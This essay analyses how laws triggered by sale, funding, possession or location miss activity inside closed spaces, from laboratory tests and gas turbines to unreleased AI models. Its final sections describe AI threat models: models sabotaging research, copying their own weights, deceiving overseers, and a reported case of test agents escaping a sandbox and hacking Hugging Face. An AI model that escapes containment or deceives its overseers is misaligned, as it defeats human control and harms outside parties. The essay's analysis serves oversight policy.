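In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased out most of its forbearance over four years. The rule added only ten words to the regulation itself, after the definition of a diagnostic product: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". In *Ten Words We Won't Miss*, Gonzalez (2025) welcomed their later removal.

Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because it exceeded the FDA's authority. The FDA did not appeal, and in September it restored the old wording (FDA, 2025). According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, this ended the agency's decades-long effort to extend its oversight.

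Opponents of the rule had serious arguments. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) lists cost to laboratories, lost innovation and harm to patient care. AABB, a blood banking and transfusion medicine association, had joined the coalition against the rule. A hospital might well drop a test for a rare disease if approval cost more than the test could earn. Theranos is also a poor guide to ordinary laboratories, because its founder committed fraud. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of deceiving investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

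Before the lawsuit, the FDA said it had the power to regulate these tests but was choosing not to use it, so a scandal might have moved it to act. The court held that the FDA had no such power. Its reasoning does not bind every other court, but the FDA will find it hard to try again without a new statute from Congress. An agency that leaves a closed space alone for decades may therefore lose the legal argument for regulating it. The exemption is still narrow, and Haynes Boone warns laboratories that a test outside the definition needs FDA clearance or approval before marketing.

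### How far the likeness to in-house AI goes

A laboratory-developed test resembles an AI model that only its developer uses. In both cases one organisation designs the product, operates it and judges whether it works, so a law that takes effect at sale may never apply. Theranos relied on its analyser's results while still developing the device, much as an AI company may give real work to a model it has not finished training.

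Theranos did report its test results to patients outside the company. This gave CMS authority over it, since CLIA applies to laboratories that report results on patients. Doctors could also notice results that did not fit the patient, and patients could pay for a second test elsewhere. When a model writes code for its own developer, nobody outside the company receives a result to compare. The model's work may still reach outsiders through software the company sells or the training of a later model, but a customer cannot easily trace a fault back to it. Problems with in-house AI are therefore probably harder to catch than the Theranos case suggests.

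The difference also weakens the case for regulating some in-house AI. A wrong clotting result can kill a patient within days, whereas a model that breaks its developer's software may only cost the developer money. The Theranos analogy supports intervention only where in-house use affects other people.

Funding triggers carry over to AI even less well. Private investors pay for most frontier models, so conditions on research grants would miss the companies that matter most. The July 2026 biology policy also leaves a gap because it does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

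### The Select Agent Program: a rule triggered by possession

The US Federal Select Agent Program does cover private laboratories. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it under a 2002 law, passed after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. They keep a list of roughly sixty germs and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one must generally register first, regardless of their purpose or whether they take federal money.

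A registered laboratory must name a responsible official, write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks the people who will have access to the listed germs. Inspectors may arrive unannounced, and some experiments, such as making a listed germ resistant to useful drugs, need separate approval. Knowingly possessing a listed germ without registering can bring up to five years in prison. The July 2026 policy leaves these rules unchanged.

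The program's main weakness is that its list omits HIV, malaria parasites and the ordinary COVID-19 virus, so most of what the labels in Reedley named would not have required registration. Ebola would have, which is why the unmarked silver bags mattered. A rule based on possession works only if someone finds out what a laboratory has, so the decision not to test the bags is hard to defend.

The list also lags behind the invention of new germs. But the agencies can add engineered ones, and in 2021 they added certain hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the original SARS virus.

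### The EU directive: a rule triggered by the work itself

In the European Union, Directive 2009/41/EC regulates the activity itself, the "contained use" of genetically modified microorganisms. This includes making, growing, storing and destroying them behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. The directive applies to whoever is responsible for the work, public or private, even if there is no product yet. Member states implement it through national law, so the details and the inspectors differ between countries.

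The user begins by assessing the risk and assigning the work to one of four classes. When in doubt between two classes, the user must normally choose the higher. The duties then increase with the class:

- Class 1 (no or negligible risk): the user notifies the national authority before first using the premises, and may then start further class 1 work without a new notification.
- Class 2 (low risk): the user notifies the authority of the work. At premises already cleared for that class, it can begin at once. Elsewhere it can generally begin after 45 days unless the authority objects.
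- Classes 3 and 4 (moderate and high risk): the user may not begin without written consent. The authority has 45 days to decide for premises already cleared for such work and 90 days for others.

National authorities must also organise inspections, and users must report accidents immediately. The directive protects trade secrets, but a company can't keep secret its name, the location of the work, the class of risk or the containment measures. Neighbours can therefore learn that risky work is under way without learning how to copy it.

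This approach avoids the lag in the American list because the directive covers a new organism as soon as somebody creates it. But the company makes the first assessment of its own risk, and even an honest scientist may not know what a modification will do until after making it. The directive also leaves out natural germs, however deadly, though separate EU rules to protect workers cover many of them.

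### One private laboratory under six rules

A hypothetical company in Ohio has twenty staff and no public money. It keeps natural plague bacteria and malaria parasites in its freezer, has engineered a seasonal flu strain to spread more easily between mammals, and runs a blood test of its own design for local doctors. The first five rules below apply to the company in Ohio, and the last would apply if it moved to the Netherlands.

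| Rule | Trigger | What it catches here | What it misses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | NIH money for genetic engineering | Nothing | Everything |
| July 2026 research policy | Federal life-science money | Nothing | Everything, including the flu experiment it was written to stop |
| FDA device rules | Marketing a medical device | Nothing while the test stays in-house | The blood test and the germs |
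| CLIA | Reporting patients' results | The blood test | All three germs |
| Select Agent Program | Possessing a listed germ | The plague bacteria | The flu, the malaria and the blood test |
| EU contained use directive | Working with modified microorganisms | The flu | The natural germs and the blood test |

In Ohio, none of the five rules covers the engineered flu, the item most likely to start a pandemic. Workplace safety law would still give the staff some protection, and a city could have its own ordinance, as Cambridge does, but no federal biosafety official would have to approve the experiment. In the Netherlands, the company would probably have to put the experiment in class 3 or higher and wait for written consent.

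A small change in the facts can change which rules apply. If the company accepted one NIH grant for genetic engineering, the Guidelines would cover the flu work, even though investors still paid for it. If it sold its blood test as a kit to other laboratories, the FDA's device rules would apply. Moving the flu experiment to a separate company with no grants could take it back outside the Guidelines, provided that no grant-holding institution sponsored it, even though the virus would be just as dangerous.

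The Select Agent Program and the EU directive would complement each other, since the first covers a list of dangerous natural germs and the second covers new engineered ones. But both rely on the company to come forward. If it didn't register the plague in Ohio or notify anyone about the flu in the Netherlands, it would be breaking the law in both places, and officials might not know about either. A DNA supplier could still notice an order for suspicious flu sequences, because the order would go outside the company. Under the November 2026 policy, suppliers don't have to check orders from privately funded buyers.

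## Company land, roads and tunnels: exemption by ownership

Most biosafety rules did not apply to the Ohio laboratory because it took no federal money, and they would not have applied in a rented building either. Ownership of a site matters less than one might expect. Location explains the exemption in only one of three other American cases, that of self-driving cars on closed courses. Tunnels in Las Vegas avoided reviews because of how the company paid for them, and gas turbines that power an AI company's data centres in Memphis ran without air permits because officials accepted that they were temporary.

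The tunnels, the turbines and Tesla's factory drives all involve companies that Elon Musk founded or leads, and he has said he would rather risk a penalty than wait for permission. These cases are therefore useful for learning what the law allows, but not for judging how most companies behave.

### Tunnels under Las Vegas

The Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling firm, is building the Vegas Loop, in which drivers carry passengers in Teslas through single-lane tunnels. Local governments have approved 68 miles of it, but only four were operating in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the route runs under public streets, which the company does not own. The Loop is private in the sense that the company operates it and finances all but a first stretch at the convention centre.

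A big transit project that takes federal money normally goes through long studies of its environmental effects and of the alternatives. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, found in an investigation with City Cast Las Vegas that the Loop skipped these studies because it takes no federal money. The region's transport planning agency had no say either. The local tourism authority funded the first stretch with $52.5 million in bonds, but this public money was local and did not trigger the federal reviews.

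Private funding had helped the company less in Los Angeles, because California law requires its own environmental review. The company and the city claimed an exemption for building in urban areas. Neighbourhood groups sued, and the company settled and looked elsewhere.

In 2024 the company also persuaded Clark County, which governs the Las Vegas Strip, to stop requiring it to hold a special permit for "amusement and transportation" systems. The permit required the company to report serious injuries and deaths immediately and gave the county extra powers to inspect. County inspectors had used it to catch speeding drivers and an unauthorised SUV in a station. The company argued that its system "did not fit squarely into the requirements", which was a reasonable point, since the same permit covers a Ferris wheel. Instead, the company now hires a professional to audit the system each year, and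 the county may review the audits and inspect when it sees fit.

State legislators later asked how The Boring Company reports injuries without the permit. The company replied in writing in February 2026 that it follows the workplace-safety rules. Those rules concern injured employees, so it was still unclear who would be told about an injured passenger.

Pollution law still applied in full. In August 2025 somebody complained anonymously to the state that the company had put untreated water into the sewers in April. Inspectors from the sewer agency, the Clark County Water Reclamation District, visited the next day and found a discharge under way. The agency's letters, collected with its *Notice to Cease and Desist* (2025), record that company staff refused to stop. A day later a superintendent disconnected the pipes in front of the inspectors, then reconnected them when he thought the inspectors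 had left. Crews eventually removed about 12 cubic yards of drilling mud and other waste from the sewers near two sites. The company admitted the discharges and agreed to pay $493,297, including $362,000 in penalties.

The agency also wrote to Object Dash, the company that owned the land at the first site, at a Texas address that the Boring Company also used. Owning the land brought an extra duty here rather than an exemption, since the agency told Object Dash that "you are responsible for all activities occurring on the premises".

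The state made a larger complaint in September 2025, when its regulators alleged nearly 800 violations over two years, ProPublica reported. Of these, 689 were for missing inspections by an independent environmental manager. The regulators could have sought more than $3 million but set the penalty at $242,800. The company disputed the allegations. It told legislators that it had hired such a manager in December 2021 and that the manager had since carried out 1,177 inspections. Both accounts could be true if the state required more than 1,177 inspections.

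Worker-safety law also applied, with mixed results. Nevada OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, fined the company more than $112,000 in 2023 after workers complained of chemical burns and ankle-deep water. The company contested the fine, and the case was still open in February 2026. In December 2024, chemicals burned two firefighters during a training drill. The agency cited the company and then withdrew the citations, which led Dina Titus, the local member of Congress, to demand an explanation from the governor. She told Fortune (2025) there were "too many cooks in the kitchen". State officials later admitted that the agency had not followed its own best practices in that inspection (Mathews, 2026, *Nevada legislators blast Boring Company over safety and environmental violations*).

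The company cites the same agencies in its favour. Its reply to the legislators lists nine state and local agencies that review its plans or inspect its sites, and more than 14 inspections in a typical week, some by private inspectors. It also reports carrying 3.5 million passengers without a passenger-related safety incident. The county can still keep a tunnel shut by withholding its occupancy certificate. In November 2026 it had not issued one for a two-mile extension, so the new tunnels missed the Las Vegas Grand Prix, according to Focal News' *Boring Co.'s Vegas Loop Paradise Road Expansion Not Approved* (2026).

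So the Loop escaped much of the public review that would have come before digging, but not the rules on how to dig. Nobody has shown that the missing studies would have prevented the spills, which broke rules already in force. Musk has argued that fines afterwards should replace permission beforehand, but it is harder to say whether they can. A penalty of $242,800 is small for a company valued at $7 billion, though the state maintains that it will deter further violations. The threat of delays to the company's expansion may have mattered more. The company had agreed with the county not to drill along additional routes until it resolved the sewer case, and it settled within about three months of the first inspection.

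### Gas turbines for xAI's data centres

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot and now part of SpaceX, has used gas turbines to power two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. The Clean Air Act requires a major source of pollution to have a permit before anyone builds or runs it, and private land is no exception. xAI's argument was about time. It said it needed no permit unless the turbines stayed for more than a year, and the local health officials who issue air permits agreed, according to E&E News' *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*.

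The first data centre opened in June 2024. Its opponents counted 35 unpermitted turbines there, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group appealed against the permit and the department's handling of the unpermitted turbines. A county board rejected the appeal by six votes to one that December, the Tri-State Defender reported. xAI told WREG, a Memphis television station, that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines at the site and had always complied with the law.

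By then xAI was running more turbines for its second data centre, Colossus 2, from a site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company in July 2025 that it needed no permit, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. The NAACP's lawyers replied that each one weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

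The temporary plant grew from 18 turbines to 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and the company announced in August that it would remove all 69. The regulator had made the exemption "contingent" on the turbines being both mobile and temporary, but in July 2026 it let 13 of them run past the 12-month limit, News From The States reported. It had also issued a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines when about 20 turbines were already running.

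In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued new emission standards with a category for temporary turbines, which it defined as those staying no longer than 24 months. The category is for "stationary" turbines, so the standards still apply to turbines that stay only briefly. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, reads the rule as confirming that xAI needed permits. But the EPA left open the possibility of later writing standards that treat portable turbines as mobile engines. Those turbines would then no longer need the permits that stationary sources need before construction, according to the law firm Clark Hill.

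The NAACP sued xAI over the Southaven turbines in April 2026, under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce it. The Justice Department asked the court to end the case, citing national security and the military's use of Grok, and the head of the EPA backed the request. The court refused on 19 October. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case on 30 October. Brown held that the turbines are not "mobile sources". She accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but found that it did not bind the court.

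The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The harm is also unsettled, because the plaintiffs' figure of 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year is what the turbines could emit, not what they were measured emitting. Still, the ruling makes an informal exemption from a friendly agency look much less safe, because neighbours can challenge it in court and penalties can reach $124,426 a day for each violation.

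### Self-driving cars on closed courses

Closed-course testing, which needs no Californian testing permit, is the clearest case of exemption by place. The company does not have to own the land, because a course behind a locked gate is not a public road even if it is leased. Waymo, Google's sister company, has for years tested its cars on part of a former air base that it leases in California's Central Valley. A company that dislikes the permit can also leave the state, as Uber did when it moved its test cars to Arizona.

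The exemption fits California's policy of having companies test away from strangers first. Nothing public suggests that Tesla's factory drives hurt anyone or that the state took any action over them.

Evidence on closed courses in general is very limited. The federal order that makes companies report crashes of automated vehicles covers only publicly accessible roads, so the national figures leave out crashes on private courses, and an outsider can't tell a course with no crashes from one with many. A company that crashes an empty prototype into a concrete block mostly harms itself, so the missing data is no reason to assume the worst. But without it, nobody can say with much confidence how well the exemption works.

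California employers must report serious workplace injuries to the state, so a company would have to report a crash on its own course that put an employee in hospital. The workplace regulator's rules can therefore apply to a course that the vehicle regulator's rules don't cover.

### Rules that stop at the fence and rules that cross it

The rules that don't apply on private property, such as California's testing permit and the federal crash-reporting order, mostly protect members of the public in shared spaces. If a company keeps the public out, the people those rules protect are not there.

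Other rules apply on private land because they don't depend on who may enter. Workplace-safety law applies when someone employs workers. In Washington State, regulators fined SpaceX $6,000 over a laboratory for its Starlink satellite business, where workers next to a production area had been exposed to its chemicals. Those workers had filed dozens of internal complaints, according to *SpaceX fights $6,000 WA fine for toxic exposure* (Ford, 2026). SpaceX contested the fine at a two-day hearing. Pollution law applies when waste enters the air or a sewer, and building and fire codes apply to structures that people will use. Inspectors can enter private premises to enforce such rules, within constitutional limits on searches.

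Criminal law also applies on company land, but Jennifer Carr, Nevada's chief environmental regulator, told legislators that environmental violations rarely lead to criminal charges, according to The Nevada Independent. As an example of one that did, she cited a case involving the owner of a mobile home.

Lawmakers can apply machine rules to private land. For decades California's workplace rules required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment whenever it was moving, even in the farmer's own field, so a driverless tractor on a farm faced a stricter rule than a driverless Tesla at a factory.

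Regulators were most likely to act when something left the site and reached people who objected. When water ran from a Boring Company property into a street near the University of Nevada, somebody filmed it and the county ordered the company to stop. Southaven's residents complained of constant noise. But even when something left the site, regulators did not always respond quickly. The sewer discharge was out of sight, and the first inspection, which followed a tip, came about four months after the discharge reportedly began. In Southaven the regulator knew about the turbines from the beginning and had approved them, so the neighbours' lawyers, rather than the regulator, challenged the exhaust in court.

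Outsiders sometimes learned of harm that stayed inside as well. Nevada OSHA learned of the burns in the tunnels because workers complained. An injured worker knows that something has gone wrong and has an agency to tell. Effects that nobody can see or feel are much easier to miss, whether inside or outside the site. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* shows that the turbines at Southaven are loud and that a drone with a thermal camera filmed them running. The neighbours would hear the same hum whether the computers powered by the turbines were answering customers' questions or training a model that no outsider has used. An air permit would limit the exhaust in both cases but would not regulate the model.

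## Why the riskiest AI work happens before release

Developers run each new model on their own computers before anyone else can use it, so the most capable model in existence is usually one that the public has never seen. That does not mean the developers are dodging a rule. Risky work collects in closed spaces in three ways:

- Sequence: people try anything new inside first. Amazon flew its drones to dummy houses before it flew them to customers.
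- Displacement: an organisation moves work to avoid a rule.
- Retention: an organisation keeps work inside because releasing it is costly or forbidden.

Only displacement is evasion, and even that may be legal. One way to recognise it is to ask what the company would have done without the rule. Amazon would still have practised on dummy houses, but a company that moved to avoid a permit would probably have stayed where it was. Retention can be ambiguous. A developer that withholds a model may be obeying a law that forbids its release, or saving the money that months of launch work would cost. Withholding the model so that a safety test required at release never applies is much closer to displacement.

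### Uber in Arizona

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee behind the wheel. It had no testing permit, although the permit cost only $150 and about twenty other companies had one. Uber argued that a car needing constant human supervision was not "autonomous" as state law defined the word. The California DMV disagreed, and a week later it revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day Uber loaded its cars onto lorries and sent them to Arizona, which required no special permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed the company.

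On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

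The move is a clear case of displacement, because the cars left the day after California acted. It shows that a company can quickly take its testing out of a regulator's reach when a neighbouring state has no equivalent rule.

California's permit might not have saved Herzberg. It required insurance, trained test drivers and reports of crashes and of occasions when the driver had to take over, but it did not require the agency to examine the software. Uber obtained a Californian permit in March 2017, a year before the crash, while it continued to test in Arizona. It had moved its tests from public roads with a permit rule to public roads without one, not to a closed space, so members of the public such as Herzberg could still be in the car's path.

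### Amazon's drone tests abroad

In July 2014 Amazon asked the FAA for permission to test delivery drones outdoors near Seattle. While it waited, it tested drones abroad. The Guardian reported in March 2015 that one of the sites was in British Columbia, about 2,000 feet from the American border. The FAA approved a drone that same month, but an Amazon vice-president, Paul Misener, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had already replaced that model with newer designs in its tests. He added that no other country had made Amazon wait more than a month or two. The FAA approved a newer drone in April.

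This was displacement too, but milder than Uber's, because Amazon left a slow regulator for a faster one and flew in Canada with the government's permission. The episode suggests that delay alone can drive testing abroad, and that an agency may spend months reviewing something its maker has abandoned. It is weak evidence on whether the Canadian tests were less safe or the FAA's caution was unnecessary. Much of the evidence also came from an Amazon executive who wanted looser rules. Some of the work later returned to the United States, at Pendleton.

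### How AI work stays inside

The riskiest AI work happens before release mostly because a developer cannot find out what a model does until the model exists, and by then some of the risk exists too. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, but someone can still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. METR also warns that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company while still in training. It therefore recommends testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

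Displacement is harder to find. A company can't easily move a frontier data centre, though it can rent computers in another country. Relabelling the work would be easier than moving it. Where a law exempts research, a developer could evade it by describing an assistant that its whole staff relies on as an experiment, though this possibility isn't evidence that any developer has done so.

AI companies may increasingly keep their models for internal use, as the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). To release a model, a company has to build filters and a user interface, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, involve its lawyers and press office, and train the model in things customers want, such as designing presentations. None of this helps the company build its next model. Patel expects the leading developer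 to care less and less about today's sales if it believes it is close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He also thinks companies may fear a political reaction to each release that puts people out of work.

His argument is a forecast about incentives, but other incentives favor release. Frontier developers need revenue to pay for their computers. Anthropic is now a listed company, and its shareholders are unlikely to be happy for long with a product that nobody can buy. A developer could satisfy shareholders by selling a weaker model and keeping the best one for itself, which would still be retention.

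### Safeguards, access and use

Some internal AI work is unusually risky because of how companies set up the models they use themselves. Kwon and Casper describe how these models differ from released ones in safeguards, access and use. An unreleased model is not necessarily more dangerous, since a released model reaches millions of people, some of them malicious.

Developers normally give customers a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with filters and limits on use. Employees may get a "helpful-only" version, designed to comply with any request. Developers know their staff and control the computers, so they accept more risk in return for a more useful research tool. In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), a Fortune article, AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed", though they gave no count.

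Some employees also have more access to a model than customers, whose requests go through an interface that limits and records them. An employee with the right permissions may rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to other software or let it direct other models. A disgruntled employee could use that access to make the model do harm, and a careless one could do the same with a badly written instruction. Checks on individual inputs and outputs may also miss what happens when several models work together. If one model changes some code and a second uses that code to launch a training run, each step could look harmless on its own.

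Companies also give internal models work they would not give the copies customers use. Some of this work affects outsiders directly. Kwon and Casper cite Elon Musk's plan for Grok to read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to decide what to show each user. Other work affects the next generation of AI. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Its AI agents can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

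More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not reached recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds a more capable successor. Still, a mistake in this kind of work could matter more than one in a customer's spreadsheet. If a model damages its successor's training data and nobody notices, the damage could affect everyone who later uses the successor.

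When testers check a model for dangerous abilities, they remove its safeguards on purpose. Suppose they want to know whether a model could break into a hospital's network. If the model refuses, they learn that its refusal training worked that time, but not whether it has the skill. A determined user might find a wording that gets past the refusal, and someone who stole the model's weights could retrain it to stop refusing. Testers therefore need to measure what the model can do without safeguards, then test separately how well the safeguards hold.

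This is sensible, but it means that the version of a model most likely to attempt harm when asked often exists only before release, when testers are asking it to. The testers rely on the evaluation environment to contain it, and a network connection left open by mistake is much harder to notice than a gap in a test track's fence.

### The gap inside Anthropic

Some of the best public evidence on how far internal models are ahead of released ones comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal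 data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The scores covered released and unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased ones, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

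Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

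Readers cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers. METR took no payment for the work, which makes its judgement easier to trust, but much of the case still depends on that judgement.

The estimate matters partly because Anthropic has set itself a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". It crosses the threshold when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it seems to have done so already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated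 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the scores of internal models show AI progress speeding up beyond a single jump when Anthropic produced Mythos. Someone who saw only the released models could argue that, apart from that jump, progress was as fast as before. A regulator who tracked only products on the market could therefore have underestimated how fast the technology was moving.

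In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton used METR's chart to compare Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one for each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 index points, or 5.4 allowing for a period when the company had rolled back its public Fable model. The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so the real gap was larger if smaller teams had some of the models earlier.

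When Epoch AI launched the original index in 2025, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. If Anthropic's version has a similar scale, 5 points is a quarter of the gap between those two models, or three to four months of progress at the pace of that period. At twice that pace, it would be about half as long.

### Why the gap grows when progress speeds up

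The capability gap between a developer's internal and released models depends on how fast its models improve and how long it keeps each one internal. If progress is steady, the gap is the rate of progress multiplied by the delay before release.

If a developer's models gain 1 point a month and reach the public four months after its staff start using them, its best internal model is always 4 points ahead of its best public one. If progress doubles to 2 points a month and the delay stays the same, the gap eventually grows to 8 points.

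Two months after progress speeds up, the last four months consist of two slow months and two fast ones, so the gap is 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6 points. After another two months, it reaches 8 points. Outsiders are then twice as far behind as they were before the speedup, even though the developer has not become more secretive or changed its release schedule.

| Points gained per month | Months before release | Gap in points |
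|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

To return to its original gap, the developer would have to halve its delay, just when its models may need more careful testing. If the delay instead grows to six months because the models are harder to make safe, the gap triples to 12 points. Patel expects both the pace and the delay to increase.

By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's gap of 5 points would have been about 2.6 at the earlier pace, if METR's figure of 1.9 is right and the company's release delay has not changed. This is only an illustration, because nobody outside the company can be sure about the delay.

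A gap in points also doesn't measure danger. A gap of 8 points may not matter much if both models are bad at hacking, while a gap of 2 points could matter a great deal if only the internal model can break into a bank. The formula assumes that the developer eventually releases a model as good as the one it uses internally. If the imaginary developer stopped releasing models, its gap would grow by 2 points every month.

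### Models held back

Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (2026), which Axios published on 24 November, reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources described the models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. The companies and outside researchers were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

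The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But some of what the unreleased models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brinton's calculation stops in late September, so it may miss the models that alarmed these employees most.

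Whether holding a model back makes people safer depends on the risk. Keeping it inside the company helps if the fear is that a customer will use it to design a weapon, because the company knows its employees and can watch them. It helps much less if the fear is that the model will deceive the people in charge of it. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A model like that could do the most damage inside the company that built it, where it may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and may help build its successor. This is why Brinton and Patel both want developers to release a model before using it for AI research.

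Anthropic's spokesperson seemed to accept part of this argument, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work, and might slow down or hold back again even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If those requirements delay releases without slowing internal work, they will protect customers from an unsafe model, but OpenAI's staff will work with it for longer and the gap between the company's internal and released models will grow.

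## When a closed environment contains harm and when it does not

Keeping a model inside the company protects outsiders only if the harm it can do stays inside too. A closed space generally contains harm when it meets three conditions:

- Known failures: the people in charge know how the thing inside can go wrong, and they built the barrier with those failures in mind.
- Independent barrier: the barrier holds however the thing inside behaves.
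- Clean exit: nothing that leaves later, such as a product, a person or a file, carries the harm out.

### From a rocket engine to a model

A rocket engine on a test stand meets these conditions fairly well. Engineers know from past failures that an engine can explode, leak fuel or burn through its casing, and they can calculate a safe distance from the amount of propellant. That distance protects people whether the engine works or bursts. The engine may leave the stand with a crack that nobody found, but in the United States the rocket it goes into generally needs a launch licence.

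A germ in a laboratory is harder to contain. Staff know how a familiar virus spreads, but they may not know what an engineered one will do. A virus does not search for gaps in a filter, so containment depends on how the staff behave. The weak point is the exit, because an infected person can leave while still feeling well. In 2004 a researcher at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, probably from virus that colleagues wrongly believed they had killed. She took the train home to Anhui province, where her mother nursed her, caught the disease and died.

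An AI model in an evaluation environment can fail all three conditions. Testers run hacking tests because they don't yet know what the model can do, so they can't list the ways it might go wrong. The barrier is software, and the model is being tested on finding flaws in software, so the skill being tested could help it escape. The exit is clean if only the scores leave, but a developer often goes on to release the model or build on it.

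A closed environment cannot fully contain harm from a model that helps train its successor, because any fault the model introduces can leave with the successor. The model also needs access to the company's real systems to do that work, which weakens the barrier between the closed environment and the outside. By the time anyone discovers a fault, the company may have retired the model that caused it.

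### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models without their customer safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. Copies of the models, working as agents on separate problems, escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

On the day OpenAI named its models, it attributed the intrusion to "a combination" of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful public model, and a stronger unreleased one, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), makes clear that the unreleased model did most of it. This was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and that only a small number of its staff used. A safety regime that began at release would therefore not have covered it.

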